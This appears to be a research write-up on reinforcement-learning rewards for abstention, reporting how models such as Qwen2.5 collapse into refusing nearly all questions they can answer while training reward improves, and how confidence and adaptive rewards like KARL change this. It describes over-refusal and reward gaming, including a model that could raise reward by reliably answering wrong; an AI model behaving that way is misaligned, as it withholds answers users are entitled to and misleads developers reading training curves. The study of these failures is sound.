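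The earlier example of 100 questions, 60 easy and 40 hard, meets the condition on scores once the penalty exceeds about 1.6. At a penalty of 9, the best policy is still to answer only the 60 easy questions, but a model trained this way could drift to answering none. As it did, its average reward would rise from −290 points towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

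GRPO adds another distortion when answers become rare. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Even with a penalty of 9, the model then learns as if the penalty were 1, with a threshold of 50 percent instead of the intended 90 percent.

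### Collapse in a real model

Che and colleagues tested the theory on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They mixed easy and hard trivia questions so that answering every question would be a losing policy. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. They used an algorithm without GRPO's division step, so that step couldn't cause the collapse.

On 500 separate questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer them. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions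 made the model stop answering the easy ones.

A single run with the 7B version also collapsed by the tenth step. It gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, then its median probability of answering recovered to 1.0, though the average reached only 0.65. A collapse can therefore be temporary, which a developer who stopped training early wouldn't discover.

This seems to conflict with TruthRL, where a similar 7B model learned to abstain selectively. Che and colleagues offer two reasons. TruthRL used a penalty of 1, at which GRPO's distortion has no effect, and its training questions may have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that a model could gain points by answering all of them. The second reason fits the runs with documents, where the binary-reward Llama model answered nearly every CRAG question and got 60 percent right. Without documents it got only 43 percent right,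 which would lose points under the ternary reward, yet the ternary model didn't collapse. The theory covers a simplified gate, while TruthRL's models could write a refusal at any point after reasoning, a case Che and colleagues didn't test. They also designed their training mixture to trigger the failure.

### Training confidence instead of abstention

Their proposed repair removes abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and developers apply the threshold only when they deploy it. For an answer with reported confidence r, where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

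α · Y + 1 − (Y − r)²

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and α, set to 2, rewards correct answers. Without the correctness term, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence would earn 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence would earn 1. A model could then increase its reward by getting hard questions reliably wrong. With α at 2, the first model earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1.

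This training raised the share of questions the 1.5B model would answer after thresholding from 47 percent to about 80, and its accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. In a single 7B run, the figures reached 98 and 94 percent. The researchers read the confidence from the network's internal state with a small added component, so they haven't shown that a model would learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

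Rewarding confidence can make a model abstain on almost every question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that the 4B Qwen 3 model abstained on 3 percent of math problems before training and on about 99 percent after training with either of two standard confidence scores, one squared and one logarithmic. Training with a variant of the logarithmic score left abstention at about half a percent. The arithmetic above would predict the collapse into abstention for a reward that scores only confidence, so rewarding confidence instead of abstention doesn't by itself prevent it.

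### Rewards that follow the knowledge boundary

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found the same tendency when they used the TruthRL reward on Natural Questions. At their smallest batch size, 64 questions per step, Llama 3.1 8B quickly reached 100 percent abstention. They call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining earns the higher ternary reward. Once every response in every group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal, so learning stops.

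KARL sets the score for abstaining according to the model's current success on the question. If any response in the group is correct, correct answers score +1, and wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1. This uses the same information as R-Tuning, but developers don't have to label the data in advance, and the labels change as the model does. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a binary reward instead, so the model learns to recall what it knows. In the second stage, all questions use the abstention reward.

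| Training on Natural Questions | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

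KARL got more questions right than the ternary reward on both models, but also more wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scored 26.0 on Llama, slightly above the ternary reward's 23.4, but only 2.1 on Qwen, where the ternary reward scored 6.8. Gao and colleagues report that KARL does better on both models, but they use a combined reliability score that gives heavy weight to answering.

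Some of the difference comes from KARL's lower threshold for answering. Suppose a group has eight responses and the other seven all attempt an answer, each with probability p of being correct. An abstention then scores +1 only if all seven are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁷. Abstaining beats answering when (1 − p)⁷ is greater than p, which is true only when p is below about 20 percent, compared with 50 percent under the ternary reward. KARL's models therefore answer more often when they are unsure. They also use more of what they have learned, since Llama gave more correct answers after training than before.

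Other researchers have changed the score for abstaining. In *TIAR* (2026), it falls from +1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds, and is 0 when half succeed. If the score falls linearly, the threshold stays at 50 percent, but the gap in expected score between answering and abstaining doubles. For solvable math problems, *Abstain-R1* scores an abstention below a wrong answer, and it rewards abstaining on separate, unanswerable problems instead.

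An adaptive reward can reinforce abstention only if the model still abstains sometimes. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, Llama stopped writing "I don't know". The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the model finished with 44.5 percent wrong answers and no refusals.
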